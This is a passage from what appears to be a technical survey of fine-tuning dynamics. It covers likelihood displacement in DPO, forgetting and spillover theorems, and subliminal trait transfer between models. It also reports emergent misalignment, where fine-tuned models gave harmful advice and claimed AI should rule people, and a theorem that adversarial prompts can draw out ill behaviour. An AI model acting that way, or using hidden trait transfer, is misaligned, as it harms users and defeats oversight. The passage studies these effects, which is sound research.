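The size of the drop in probability does not show whether it is harmful. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but much of it went to variants such as "yes". The harmful cases paired tokens with similar meanings. Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training with many examples or long responses, or the initial SFT. Most of these explanations do not apply to training with one prompt and one-token responses, and the results were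 similar without SFT.

### A similarity score for whole responses

For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. The same unembeddings produce the logits at every position, so lowering a rejected token at one position also changes the predictions wherever the model has a similar hidden vector. Razin and colleagues summarise this in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $s^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $s^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

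$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle s^+, s^-\rangle - \|s^+\|^2$$

If $s^+ = (2,0)$, a rejected response with $s^- = (0,2)$ gives a score of −4, and one with $s^- = (2,0)$ gives 0. If the second response were twice as long with the same average vector, it would have $s^- = (4,0)$ and a score of 4. Length has this effect because hidden vectors tend to point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products were positive. A length-normalised version of the score uses averages instead of sums.

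The theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2, and the score simplifies this by setting them all to 1. Most of the coefficients were positive in practice. The score still predicted displacement when Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five levels of the score. A higher level always led to a larger fall in the preferred responses' log-probability, and with the lowest scores these responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the similarity of their last hidden vectors predicted displacement.

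### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. They sampled two responses per prompt from each model and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. If both responses were of the same type, they used a reward model to choose between them. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

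Both models already refused most prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one of two similar responses moved probability to the opposite behaviour. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of harmful responses.

DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again, so the filter had to discard at least 85% of the data. Most of the high-scoring pairs contained two responses of the same type, so using labels to drop such pairs might achieve much of the same effect here. General instruction data has no simple labels of this kind, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering helps there. They also expect displacement to be benign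 in many ordinary uses of DPO.

### How one update affects other responses

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace displacement to the way a single update spreads. If a model with logits takes a small gradient step on prompt $x_u$, its log-probabilities on prompt $x$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x) \approx -\eta\; A(x)\; K(x,x_u)\; G(x_u)$$

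- $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on $x_u$. For SFT it is the vector of current probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 elsewhere.
- $K$ is the neural tangent kernel of the logits at the current weights. It determines how much of the push on $x_u$ carries over to $x$.
- $A$ subtracts the average change under the current policy, because probabilities must sum to 1.

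For the earlier SFT step on $c$, $-G$ is $(-0.70, -0.29, 0.99)$, and $K$ leaves it unchanged because the logits are separate. Its average under the base probabilities is −0.564, and subtracting that average gives log-probability changes of −0.14, 0.27 and 1.55.

For long responses, each position contributes its own term, and $K$ depends on both the prompt and the tokens written so far. Ren and Sutherland tested the implications for SFT on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Rephrased versions of the demonstrated response became more likely at first because they were similar to it. As the model learned the demonstration, $G$ shrank, this effect weakened, and the rephrasings began to lose probability.

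Responses that the training data paired with other prompts kept gaining probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that SFT strengthens some hallucinations in this way, so that a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. They call this explanation hypothetical, and they measured the probabilities of fixed responses rather than errors in generated text.

### The squeezing effect

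Preference training also lowers the probability of rejected responses, which reverses the sign of $G$. The table shows what one such step does to the toy base model, with separate logits and a learning rate of 1.

| Answer pushed down | Probability of $a$ | Probability of $b$ | Probability of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 |
| $a$ | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.011 |
| $b$ | 0.902 | 0.091 | 0.006 |
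| $c$ | 0.783 | 0.215 | 0.002 |

Pushing down $c$ takes only 0.008 from $c$ itself, but $b$ loses 0.075 and $a$ gains all of it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a small step that pushes down $y^-$, another answer $y$ gains only if

$$\pi(y) + \pi(y^-) > \sum_{y'}\pi(y')^2$$

The right-hand side is 0.574 for the base model. Every other answer may pass this test if $y^-$ is likely, but perhaps only the most likely answer does if $y^-$ is unlikely and the policy is concentrated. Ren and Sutherland prove for logistic regression that the pushed-down answer always loses probability and the most likely alternative always gains it.

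DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response, which can cancel the squeezing effect. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the two updates have equal and opposite effects on all other logits. This cancellation fails in longer responses because, after the first token that differs, the model predicts from different prefixes. Squeezing therefore cannot explain the single-token experiments, but it may add to displacement in long responses.

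DPO does little to avoid pushing down responses that are already unlikely. Its gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, which depends on the change from the base model, so this factor starts at one half however improbable the rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images and text, attributes squeezing to these easy negatives, because their gradients often remain too large.

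Ren and Sutherland found that every kind of response they tracked during DPO lost probability, except one made by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The log-probability of this response rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The rise shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but the most likely tokens need not form a sensible answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models repeat phrases after preference training.

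They also think squeezing partly explains why on-policy data works better, since responses the model has just sampled are rarely very unlikely. But on-policy sampling at the start is not enough to prevent displacement, which occurred in the refusal experiment even though the responses came from the models themselves.

### Remedies and their costs

A common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred response. In the displaced policy from the start of this section, the DPO loss is 0.147 lower than for the base model, but $-\log\pi(b)$ is 1.065 higher. With an SFT weight above 0.14, this policy therefore has a higher combined loss than the base model. However, the SFT term also trains the model to imitate the preferred response, which may only be the better of two poor ones. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less than filtering did.

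Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead weaken the push on the rejected response by a factor $f$ below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

They compare one small step on this loss with one on the DPO loss. The difference in the preferred response's log-probability is $1-f$ times a positive multiple of $\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+),\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\rangle$. On UltraFeedback, this inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so weakening the downward push on the rejected response usually leaves the preferred response with a higher probability than a DPO step would. For 81.7% of pairs, the same change reduced the margin between the responses.

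Reducing $f$ slightly does not rule out displacement. At $f = 0.9$, the displaced policy still lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.565, and it would raise the loss only if $f$ were below about 0.25. The constant $\beta\log Z$ also no longer cancels when $f$ differs from 1, so DPO-Shift loses DPO's equivalence to reward-based training.

Llama 3-8B predicted the preferred test responses much better after DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$ than after DPO, with perplexities of 4.5 and 19.0 respectively (lower is better). The effect on answer quality was less clear. On MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, DPO scored 6.51, while DPO-Shift scored 6.12 at $f = 0.5$, 6.74 at $f = 0.9$ and 6.44 at $f = 0.95$. For Qwen 2-7B, no constant $f$ beat DPO's 6.88, but raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. At $f = 1.05$, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

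Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model won only 47% of comparisons with a model trained by the ordinary recipe, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This method is suitable only when the rejected responses are reasonable, because SFT teaches the model to produce them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) takes a more theoretical approach, changing the divergence from which the loss is derived.

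### What rejected responses contribute

No longer lowering the probability of rejected responses would stop squeezing, but it could also make the model worse. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided the DPO gradient into a part that raises the probability of preferred responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. At several points in training, they measured whether each part moved the model towards the responses it would give when training ended.

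Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback. On new prompts from the same dataset, the raising part accounted for most of the movement toward the model's final responses. On prompts from another dataset, the lowering part opposed this movement early in training but drove it later, when the raising part began to oppose it. Removing the lowering part early or the raising part late reduced win rates, so each part was useful even while it opposed the movement. They suggest that rejected responses help DPO generalise to new prompts. Measuring the movement cannot establish this on its own, because the model's final responses may not be good.

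They also warn against explaining a whole training run by the effect of one update. In reinforcement learning, the single-update and whole-run views lead to different conclusions about exploration. *SPS* (2026) reports that lowering the probability of unlikely, poorly rewarded tokens concentrates probability on the most likely token, which would reduce exploration. In the PPO and GRPO runs of Wang and colleagues, the part of the updates that lowers probabilities consistently moved the model away from its final responses, which they interpret as sustaining exploration. They did not establish whether this led to better responses.

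Wrong answers can help even when the model is trained to imitate them. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that SFT on incorrect reasoning improved results on tasks outside the training domain. Hou and colleagues also found a benefit from adding incorrect solutions. The training loss in *Learning from Mistakes* fell more gradually than with correct reasoning, which the paper attributes to more varied examples. The slower fall fits this explanation, but it could have other causes, such as incorrect reasoning being harder to predict.

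A model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers, according to a 2025 result by Hamdan and Yuret. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites this result and trains a separate model to write plausible but incorrect reasoning. In DPO, though, near misses may carry a greater risk of displacement, since CHES filtering is more likely to remove a pair when the rejected response closely resembles the preferred one.

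## Changes outside the training data

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to prompts unrelated to the training data. Spillover is any change on inputs that the fine-tuning data did not target, whether the answers get worse, better or just different. Forgetting is the kind of spillover in which the model loses abilities that the base model had, as when it learns to answer chemistry questions and gets worse at programming. Forgetting has its own literature because developers can measure it with ordinary benchmarks, while other kinds of spillover may show up only on questions that developers didn't think to ask.

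### Forgetting and distance from the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting after SFT and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, so that they could compare models that did equally well on the new task. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their performance on six unrelated benchmarks. The SFT models lost much more, especially after training on mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions involved the same trade-off between new and old tasks in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

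Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best one they found was the KL divergence from the base model on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

A developer can compute this without data from the old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model can do.

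The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on a three-layer image classifier, not a language model, in which a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The classifier first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained only on the digits, where any even digit counted as correct for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. The KL divergence in the opposite direction gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, and measures of how far the weights had moved gave values between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71.

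Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the labels used to train the classifier. Many labellings of the digits are correct, and SFT copies whichever one it receives, such as 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd one. They computed the correct labelling closest to the base model's own predictions, and SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. SFT therefore does not necessarily forget more, and its usual disadvantage comes from the labels it has to copy.

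### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two obvious ways. It trains on the model's own responses, and it lowers the probability of incorrect ones. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry questions:

| | Correct responses only | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the current policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
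| Responses from other sources | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the current policy and runs SFT on the correct responses. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. The two on-policy methods (top row) behaved alike, reaching a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence and less forgetting than the two in the bottom row. The important difference was therefore the use of on-policy data rather than negative examples.

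The theoretical explanation starts from filtering, which restricts the base model to responses that pass a check. The filtered policy has the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ of all policies that always pass. In the three-answer example, if $b$ and $c$ both pass, the filtered policy is (0, 0.967, 0.033), with a divergence of $-\log 0.30 \approx 1.20$. A demonstrator who always answers $c$ also passes every time, but imitating that demonstrator gives a divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.61$.

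Shenfeld and colleagues treat each policy gradient update as a round of this filtering, which moves the policy towards its own passing responses. Under their theorem, policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ among all policies in the model class that always pass. The detailed version requires the class to be an exponential family, which they acknowledge neural networks generally are not. It also requires each update to fit the filtered responses almost exactly, with errors that add up to a finite total.

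Ordinary gradient steps do not meet that last condition even in the three-answer example. With separate logits and very small steps, $b$ again gains faster than $c$. By the time 99% of answers pass, $c$ has fallen from 1% to about 0.2%, while in the closest policy it would have risen to 3.3%. The policy's KL divergence is then 1.16, and the minimum at that pass rate is 1.14, so the theorem is nearly right about the distance here even though it gives the wrong final policy.

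The theorem also does not match the experiments, because it minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, while the best predictor of forgetting was $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi)$. The second divergence is infinite for any policy that never gives a wrong answer the base model sometimes gives, so it cannot be used to rank perfect policies. The theorem also does not address old tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no explanation for why a larger divergence on the new task should damage other abilities.

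### One mode or several

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning on other tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) or Countdown (arithmetic puzzles). They then measured the average loss of accuracy on the remaining tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. The SFT data came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

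| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

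This is surprising if one thinks of SFT as mode covering and reinforcement learning as mode seeking, because a method that covers every peak should keep old abilities better than one that concentrates on a single peak. Chen and colleagues modeled this with one-dimensional bell curves. In their model, the ideal policy has a large peak for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task, and forgetting is the loss of overlap with the old peak.

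If the trained policy has only one peak, it has to give up part of the old peak to reach the new one. SFT then loses less of the overlap than mode-seeking training (0.64 versus 0.70), as the usual intuition predicts. SFT stretches the curve across both peaks, while mode-seeking training moves the whole curve.

The result reverses if the policy starts with two peaks, one near the old knowledge and one partway to the new task. Mode-seeking training then moves the second peak to its target and barely changes the first. SFT loses 0.12 of the overlap because it moves probability from the old peak to cover the new data. The SFT samples in this simulation come only from the new task, as they usually do in practice, so nothing in the loss preserves the old peak. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-peak case. They also found that mode-seeking training begins to forget when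 the new task is far from anything the policy already does. The simulation supports their intuition, but they leave a proof to future work.

Their experiments on language models also suggest that on-policy data is the main cause. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method without GRPO's advantage estimate, led to less learning than GRPO but similarly little forgetting in most cases.

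Training data can limit forgetting without being fully on-policy. Qwen models that generated new responses at the start of each epoch forgot little or nothing, and they matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task. But the models still forgot a great deal when they trained on correct responses that they had generated only once, before training.

The first of these results is difficult to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. A model's own correct responses are samples from the policy closest to the model among those that always pass, so SFT on them should end near that policy and cause little forgetting. But when Llama-3.2-1B trained on such responses for IFEval, its KL divergence from the base model reached 52, compared with 2.6 under GRPO. Training must have moved the model far past that policy. Overfitting is a plausible reason, since there were at most five responses per prompt,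 and it would also explain why using new responses in each epoch helped.

Chen and colleagues also tested the KL prediction directly and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B had a lower divergence after SFT on its own responses than after SFT on the larger model's (39 versus 48), but it forgot more (35 points versus 29). The scale also differs between tasks. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 71 and no forgetting, while SFT on IFEval produced a divergence of 61 and a loss of 26 points. These estimates used only 100 examples each, but they suggest that a developer cannot expect one KL limit to prevent forgetting on every task.

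### A lower bound on spillover

The results on forgetting are mostly empirical. For spillover in general, *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves that, in the kernel regime, some fine-tuning must change a model's outputs on inputs outside the training data. In the earlier two-weight model, with gradients $(1, 0)$ for the training input and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the test input, moving the training output by 1 moved the test output by 0.6.

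The theorem generalises this calculation. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of gradients of the model's outputs on input $x$, before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all combinations of the gradients at the fine-tuning examples. In the kernel regime, gradient descent moves the weights almost entirely within this space. Now choose a set of evaluation inputs that fine-tuning was not supposed to affect. The tangent-space overlap is the largest $\gamma$ for which

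$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{eval}}\,\|J_x v\|^2 \;\ge\; \gamma^2\,\|v\|^2 \qquad\text{for every } v \text{ in the fine-tuning tangent space}$$

If the overlap is positive, every direction available to fine-tuning changes the evaluation outputs. In the two-weight model, the tangent space is the first axis and $\gamma$ is 0.6.

Let $r$ be the vector of initial errors on the fine-tuning examples and $\sigma$ the largest singular value of their combined gradient matrix. If gradient descent on the squared loss fits all the examples, then, for some constant $c$,

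$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{eval}}\,\|f(x;\hat\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)\|^2 \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

The theorem also assumes that the examples' gradients are linearly independent, that gradients change slowly near the starting weights, and that the initial errors are small enough for the kernel regime to hold. In the proof, the weights must move at least about $\|r\|/\sigma$ to remove the errors. They move almost entirely within the tangent space, where each unit of distance changes the evaluation outputs by at least $\gamma$ in root mean square. In the two-weight model, correcting an error of 1 gives a spillover of $\tfrac12(0.6)^2 = 0.18$.

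Developers often try to protect other behaviour by keeping the weights close to where they started, but the theorem shows why this can fail. If all gradients in the two-weight model were 100 times larger, the weights would need to move only 0.01 instead of 1, but the test output would still change by 0.6. The bound would also stay the same, because $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ would grow by the same factor.

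The smallest update can cause spillover that a larger one avoids. Moving the weights by $(1, -0.75)$ also changes the training output by 1, but leaves the test output unchanged. This update has length 1.25, whereas the one that gradient descent finds has length 1. Avoiding spillover here requires moving the weights farther, in a direction that cannot be determined from the training example alone. A strong enough penalty on movement reduces spillover, but only by preventing the model from fully learning the new examples, so the theorem no longer applies.

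The bound weakens as the fine-tuning dataset grows. Each new example can add a direction to the tangent space, and $\gamma$ depends on the direction with the least effect on the evaluation inputs. Suppose the two-weight model gets a second training example with gradient $(0, 1)$ and an error of 1. The tangent space is now the whole plane, which includes the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. Moving the weights in that direction doesn't change the test output, so $\gamma$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet the actual change in the test output rises from 0.6 to 1.4.

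The theorem applies only when there are far fewer outputs than weights, which limits what it can establish about language models. If every logit counts as an output, 6,000 responses of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000 have about 77 billion outputs, and many models have fewer weights than that.

Awasthi and colleagues ran their experiments on linear regression and simple non-linear networks, not language models. The most complex network had a single attention layer. Spillover rose with the overlap between the two groups of inputs, and penalizing weight movement did not remove it. In another experiment, outputs changed more on evaluation inputs that were farther from the training inputs, which they take as evidence that spillover does not depend on closeness. But they made those inputs more distant by increasing their variance, which also tends to make them larger, and in a linear model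 larger inputs magnify the effect of any change in the weights. The experiment shows that distance does not prevent spillover, but it is weaker evidence about inputs that are distant without being larger.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning on one model's output can pass a trait to another model, even when the data doesn't refer to that trait. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls. Cloud and co-authors called this effect subliminal learning and found that it occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

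A theorem explains why it matters that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes a small gradient step from those weights that lowers some loss, such as one that rewards liking owls. The student then takes one small gradient step from the same weights to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs. To first order, the student's step cannot raise its own value of the loss that the teacher lowered, so it does not move the student away from the teacher.

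For a squared imitation loss the proof is short. If the teacher's weights moved by $\Delta_T$, its outputs on the imitation inputs changed by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the gradients on those inputs. The student's step is then $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J\Delta_T$, and

$$\langle \Delta_S, \Delta_T\rangle = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

In the two-weight model, suppose the teacher learned its trait by moving its weights by $(1, 0)$. On an unrelated input with gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$, its output changed by 0.6. A student that starts from the same weights and matches this output moves its weights by $(0.36, 0.48)$, so it picks up 36% of the trait. If the student had different starting weights, its gradients would have no particular relation to the teacher's, and the argument would fail.

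The theorem allows the inner product to be zero, so it does not guarantee that the student acquires anything. It covers only one gradient step, and it does not apply to a teacher that received its trait through a prompt, as in the owl experiment, because that teacher's weights never changed.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied what happens over many training steps. Their teacher was a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and was trained only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

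At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the imitation gradient with the gradient that would improve digit recognition. The two had a positive inner product on 78% of steps but were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075. This weak alignment still caused the transfer. When they removed the aligned part of each update, the student imitated the teacher just as well but recognised only 10% of digits. A temporary KL penalty that weakened the alignment early in training left accuracy at 49%. Removing the aligned part is hard to use as a safeguard because a developer would have to know in advance which trait to look for.

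*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. Here the vector is the average difference that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's number sequences shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a model without the prompt produced numbers that transmitted the trait. This account covers prompted teachers, which the theorem leaves out.

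It also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students mostly came to prefer those for which adding the vector directly changed the model's stated preference, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. The vector had no such effect for four animals, and preferences for those animals did not transfer. A preference for peacocks seemed to be an exception because it had not transferred after two epochs, but it did after ten.

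The theorem shows that a shared starting point permits transfer, but the size of the effect depends on training details that the theorem does not cover. Blank and colleagues saw traits transfer only with LoRA, not with full fine-tuning, and only with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Under plain gradient descent, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominated the updates, outweighing the small, consistent push along the vector. The theorem, however, applies to plain gradient descent and does not extend to Adam. For example, suppose the teacher moved by $(1, -1.2)$ and the imitation input has gradient $(1, 0.1)$. A gradient step has a positive inner product with the teacher's movement, but Adam's early update is close to $(1, 1)$, which gives an inner product of about −0.2.

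### Emergent misalignment

Betley and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code that the user had not asked for. The models then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including advice that would injure the user and claims that AI should rule over people. This kind of spillover is called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show it. Neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it.

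Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions many times and having another language model score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that score below 30. Later studies produced the effect with bad medical and financial advice, with reinforcement learning, and in models of many sizes.

One explanation is that a general solution is easier to learn than a narrow one. A model can fit the insecure code by learning to be harmful either in general or only when it writes code. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument of Soligo and co-authors, who found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on a similar internal representation of misalignment. The general solution reached a lower loss, was more stable, and had more influence on the model's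 predictions of pre-training text than the narrow one.

A linear example shows how gradient descent could favour the general solution. Suppose one weight controls harmfulness in general and another controls it only in code. The general weight has a stronger effect, so the gradient is $(2, 1)$ for a coding prompt and $(2, 0)$ for any other prompt. Training that moves the coding output by 1 changes the weights by $(0.4, 0.2)$, which moves the output on other prompts by 0.8. Changing only the narrow weight would also fit the data without affecting other prompts, but it would need a larger change.

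Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. No run had a clearly better alignment score at an equal or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell. This agrees with the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, but changing the learning rate is a weak way to search for alternatives, and they tried it on only one model and one dataset.

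Two kinds of measurement connect the effect to the spillover theorem, although neither tests the theorem. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated prompts. The shifts were more similar where the activations on the two sets of prompts had overlapped before fine-tuning.

Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers from models already fine-tuned on insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model (chance is 50%). These models were already misaligned, so the results do not establish that gradient similarity drove the shift toward misalignment at the start of training.

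Forgetting may also contribute, because a chat model's safety behaviour comes from late stages of training, which fine-tuning might partly undo. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pre-trained models they were built from. Each pair's harmlessness scores on individual questions had an average correlation of about 0.3, and their typical scores usually differed. Emergent misalignment is therefore not simply a return to the pre-trained model's behaviour, though some of that behaviour seems to persist.

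Another of their results is hard to explain by harmful content alone. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both datasets led to broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers led to more.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dispute how researchers measure the effect. Many studies use fewer than ten questions. With eight equally weighted questions, a model that always answers one harmfully and the rest well has a misalignment rate of 12.5%. They also cite a 2025 study by Dickson, which found that the rate is highly sensitive to the response format, and a 2026 study by Gupta and co-authors, which found that the same answers can yield substantially different rates under different judges or thresholds. Gupta and co-authors add that the rate does not distinguish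 misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Domingues and colleagues propose a benchmark called EMERGE, with 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, including deception, flattery, discrimination and hostility to humans. It compares each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. It excludes test items on the subject of the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. For 12 of its 13 fine-tuning datasets, it includes a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. They applied the benchmark to eight open models. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, in contrast to the result for upvoted chemistry answers. This suggests that the harmful answers are the cause. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some differences between models could be due to chance.

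Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed greatly in which behaviours had changed. An earlier study by Wang and co-authors also found that insecure code led to more control-seeking and privacy violations, while incorrect advice led to more directly harmful recommendations. If all of these models had learned only a single general solution, their behaviour should be more alike. They might instead share one general direction of change, with additional changes specific to each model's dataset.

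Other researchers propose that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model learned in pre-training, or that the model responds to the intentions its training data implies. The second idea fits the educational control particularly well, because that code was also insecure and only the stated reason for it differed. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of models, data and training methods, so researchers cannot use the existing results to choose between them.

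## Whether fine-tuning removes a behaviour or makes it rarer

A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may have lost the ability to comply, or may only have become less likely to. The difference matters because users can send unusual prompts and other developers can fine-tune the model again. Removal here means that a behaviour is negligibly rare on every prompt in a stated range and does not quickly return under further training. Attenuation means that the behaviour is rarer than before but can still occur or come back. Concealment means that it is rare on the prompts developers test but common on others.

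Training with a KL penalty makes a behaviour rarer but does not remove it. The optimal policy only reweights the base model's probabilities, so any answer with a positive base probability and a finite reward keeps a positive probability. In the three-answer example, the wrong answer $a$ falls from 70% to 0.27% at $\beta = 0.1$, and to about one in seven million at $\beta = 0.05$. At 0.27%, the chance of seeing $a$ at least once in 1,000 samples is still 93%. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so no fine-tuning method removes an answer completely. A rate of one in seven million would be negligible for many purposes, but only if it were as low on other prompts.

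### A theorem about adversarial prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain premises it is not. They give every sentence a behaviour score between −1 and 1 and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+$$

The ill-behaved component $P_-$ must have an expected score of at most some $\gamma < 0$ after any prompt whatsoever. The two components must also remain distinguishable. In text drawn from $P_-$, their predictions for the next sentence must differ by a KL divergence of more than $D$ on average, however long the text already is. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

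$$\frac{1}{D}\left(\log\frac1w + \log\frac1\varepsilon + \log 4\right)$$

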